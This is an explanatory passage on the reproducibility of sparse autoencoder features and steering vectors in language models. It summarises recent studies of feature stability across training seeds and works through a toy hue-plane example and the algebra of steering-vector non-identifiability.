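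The share of features that recur can depend heavily on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activations well, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have settled. The experiment varied the amount of data and not the seed, but it suggests that some low match rates in the literature may result from short training.

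### Unstable features and the space they span

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent.

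The researchers tested how much stable and unstable features matter by switching off random sets of each and measuring how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word. They switched off four times as many unstable features because those are active less often, but this still did much less damage than switching off the stable ones. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

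The unstable features of different runs did not match one by one, but together they occupied much the same part of the space. This can happen when two runs learn features along different axes in the same plane. In an invented example, a network represents the hue of a colour as a direction in a plane, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. One SAE learns features for red, green and blue, while another learns features for yellow, cyan and magenta.

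Both SAEs can rebuild every colour exactly with at most two active features. In coordinates, red is (1, 0), and the second SAE builds it from yellow and magenta:

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

The first SAE likewise builds yellow from red and green. If all hues are equally common, neither SAE has an advantage. The plane is the same in both runs, yet each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. A researcher with the first SAE might report that the network has a feature for red but none for yellow, and a researcher with the second might report the opposite.

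Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable features effectively filled about 60 per cent of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variation in any other set of vectors, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their direction worked almost as well on another run's. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

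### Retraining the network as well

Features from SAEs trained on two different networks can't be compared directly by cosine similarity, because the networks' spaces aren't aligned. One solution is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate how strongly the features activate. Peng and colleagues did this for a Gemini embedding model and a Llama-based one, with an SAE of 131,072 features on each. About 11,000 features had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. However, this study compared two different models rather than two training runs of the same model.

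In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) retrained small networks that learn to solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, they trained three networks, and on each network three SAEs with 512 features. After matching, features from SAEs on the same network had an average cosine of only 0.353, and 1.5 per cent exceeded 0.7. Matched random directions in 128 dimensions would reach about 0.25, so the individual features were hardly reproducible.

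Patil and colleagues also measured each feature's causal effect by subtracting its contribution from the hidden layer and seeing where the network's solution changed. For the heat equation, 80 per cent of the change fell within an average of 17 per cent of the domain, compared with 70 per cent of the domain for the directions of greatest variance, found by principal component analysis. They report that this localisation was stable across retrained networks for four of the six equations, and conclude that it is a property of the network and not of any particular SAE.

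The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It measured localisation with only one of the three SAEs on each network, so it did not test whether localisation holds across SAE seeds. Localisation may also follow from sparsity itself. If a feature has direction d and strength z at some point, and w contains the output weights, removing the feature changes the output there by z × (w · d). Since w · d is the same at every point, the output changes only where the feature is active. On average, a feature was active at 15 to 28 per cent of points. Almost any SAE this sparse would therefore produce fairly local effects, whatever the network had learned.

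Their comparison with known physical quantities is more informative about retraining. In each network, they looked for the feature that correlated best with a quantity such as the steepness of the solution. The best correlation averaged between 0.68 and 0.94, depending on the equation, and varied little across the three networks. A researcher could therefore find a feature with a physical interpretation in every run, although picking the best of 512 features makes this easier.

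### A useful decomposition or the network's own list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the space, not a complete list of the features the network uses. The interpretable features missing from other runs support this, as does the hue example, in which both sets of features are equally correct. But not all features are arbitrary, since about half of those in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run.

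Peng and colleagues offer a theory of why features might recur. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and that these atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any other list of the same size that describes the activations with equally few features must contain the same atoms. They also prove that smaller SAEs should recover the most common atoms if they are trained well and with suitable sparsity. Consistent with this, 72.6 per cent of the features in their 4,096-feature Gemini SAE had matches in every larger SAE.

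The theorem assumes that no small group of atoms can cancel out. The hue example breaks this assumption, because equal amounts of red, green and blue add up to zero. So the theorem shows only that real networks would have a unique list if they had no planes like the hue plane. High agreement among common features suggests that the theory fits part of the space, while the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that it fails in another part.

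Other researchers, including Song and colleagues, argue that consistency is attainable and that the field should require it. Lim and colleagues report that Song's group found frequently active features to be more consistent. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives a strong reason to check consistency. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed, so retraining revealed a failure that the explanations alone would have missed.

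Whether consistency is attainable depends partly on what researchers will give up for it:

- **More training.** In GPT-2, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.
- **A ReLU design.** At similar sparsity, 81 per cent of ReLU features were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK. But the ReLU SAE captured 83 per cent of the variance in the activations and the TopK SAE 89 per cent.
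- **Pooling.** Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to start a new SAE. It was more stable and rebuilt the activations almost as well as before, but it required training several SAEs first.
- **Weight regularisation.** Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of a TopK SAE. The strictly shared portion of live features rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

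The last result is less impressive in absolute numbers. At k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the 35 per cent that were shared amount to about 600. Without the penalty, the SAE could have had up to about 330 shared features. The number of shared features may have only about doubled, while most of the others disappeared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller SAE, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. However, adding a surviving feature to the network's activations changed the text in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials, compared with 6.3 per cent without the penalty.

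Researchers may not need to train many SAEs each time they test consistency. Lim and colleagues predicted a feature's stability from six of its properties in a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to what the team had expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models but less well on GPT-2, so researchers would still need to retrain some SAEs to check it on a new kind of model.

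A feature that reappears in nearly every run is a reasonable candidate for something the network encodes. When a feature is unstable, it is often better to describe the plane or larger subspace it shares with other features. One SAE cannot provide a complete inventory of a network's features, so failing to find a feature for deception, for example, would be weak evidence that the network has none.

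### What a steering vector represents

Researchers also find directions without an SAE. To get a steering vector for formality, they can average a network's activations on formal prompts and subtract the average on informal ones. They then add the resulting vector, v, to the activations while the network generates text. If the text becomes more formal, adding v affects formality, but v may not represent it.

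Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. For small changes, steering with strength α alters the network's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to the activations. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then

J(v + n) = Jv

and v + n steers the network exactly as v does. Unlike the rescaling of activations discussed earlier, this leaves the network unchanged.

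Suppose the output depends only on the first of two activation coordinates. Adding v = (2, 0) or v′ = (2, 5) to the activation then changes the output in the same way, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.37. But they can rank texts differently when a researcher uses them to measure formality. For two texts with activations (3, −1) and (1, 2), the dot products with v are 6 and 2, so the first text seems more formal. The dot products with v′ are 1 and 12, so the second text seems more formal. Since both vectors steer the output equally well, steering can't show which ranking is right.

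Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on a Llama and a Qwen model with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The average scores differed by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. They also extracted vectors by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposing directions (cosine −0.54), but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

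These results are weaker evidence than the algebra. The added vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If the steering vectors were much longer, the addition would hardly have changed their direction. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. When the team instead added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the network's output scores shifted 54 to 105 per cent as much as under steering. The outputs were therefore far from identical, even if the classifiers detected little difference.

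It is also unclear how many directions have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate this from how activations vary over 200 prompts, which can reveal at most 200 directions of variation in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a vector in a direction where activations rarely vary may still affect the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

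Even so, the argument holds wherever several vectors produce the same behaviour. Experiments can directly support the claim that adding v makes this network's text more formal, because that claim is about an intervention. Saying that the network represents formality along v also implies that v is better than the alternatives, which requires other evidence. For example, a researcher could check whether activations along v predict the formality of new texts, and whether independent sets of prompts yield nearly the same direction. After retraining the network, the researcher would have to extract a new vector and compare its effects with those of v, since the old coordinates may no longer mean the same thing.
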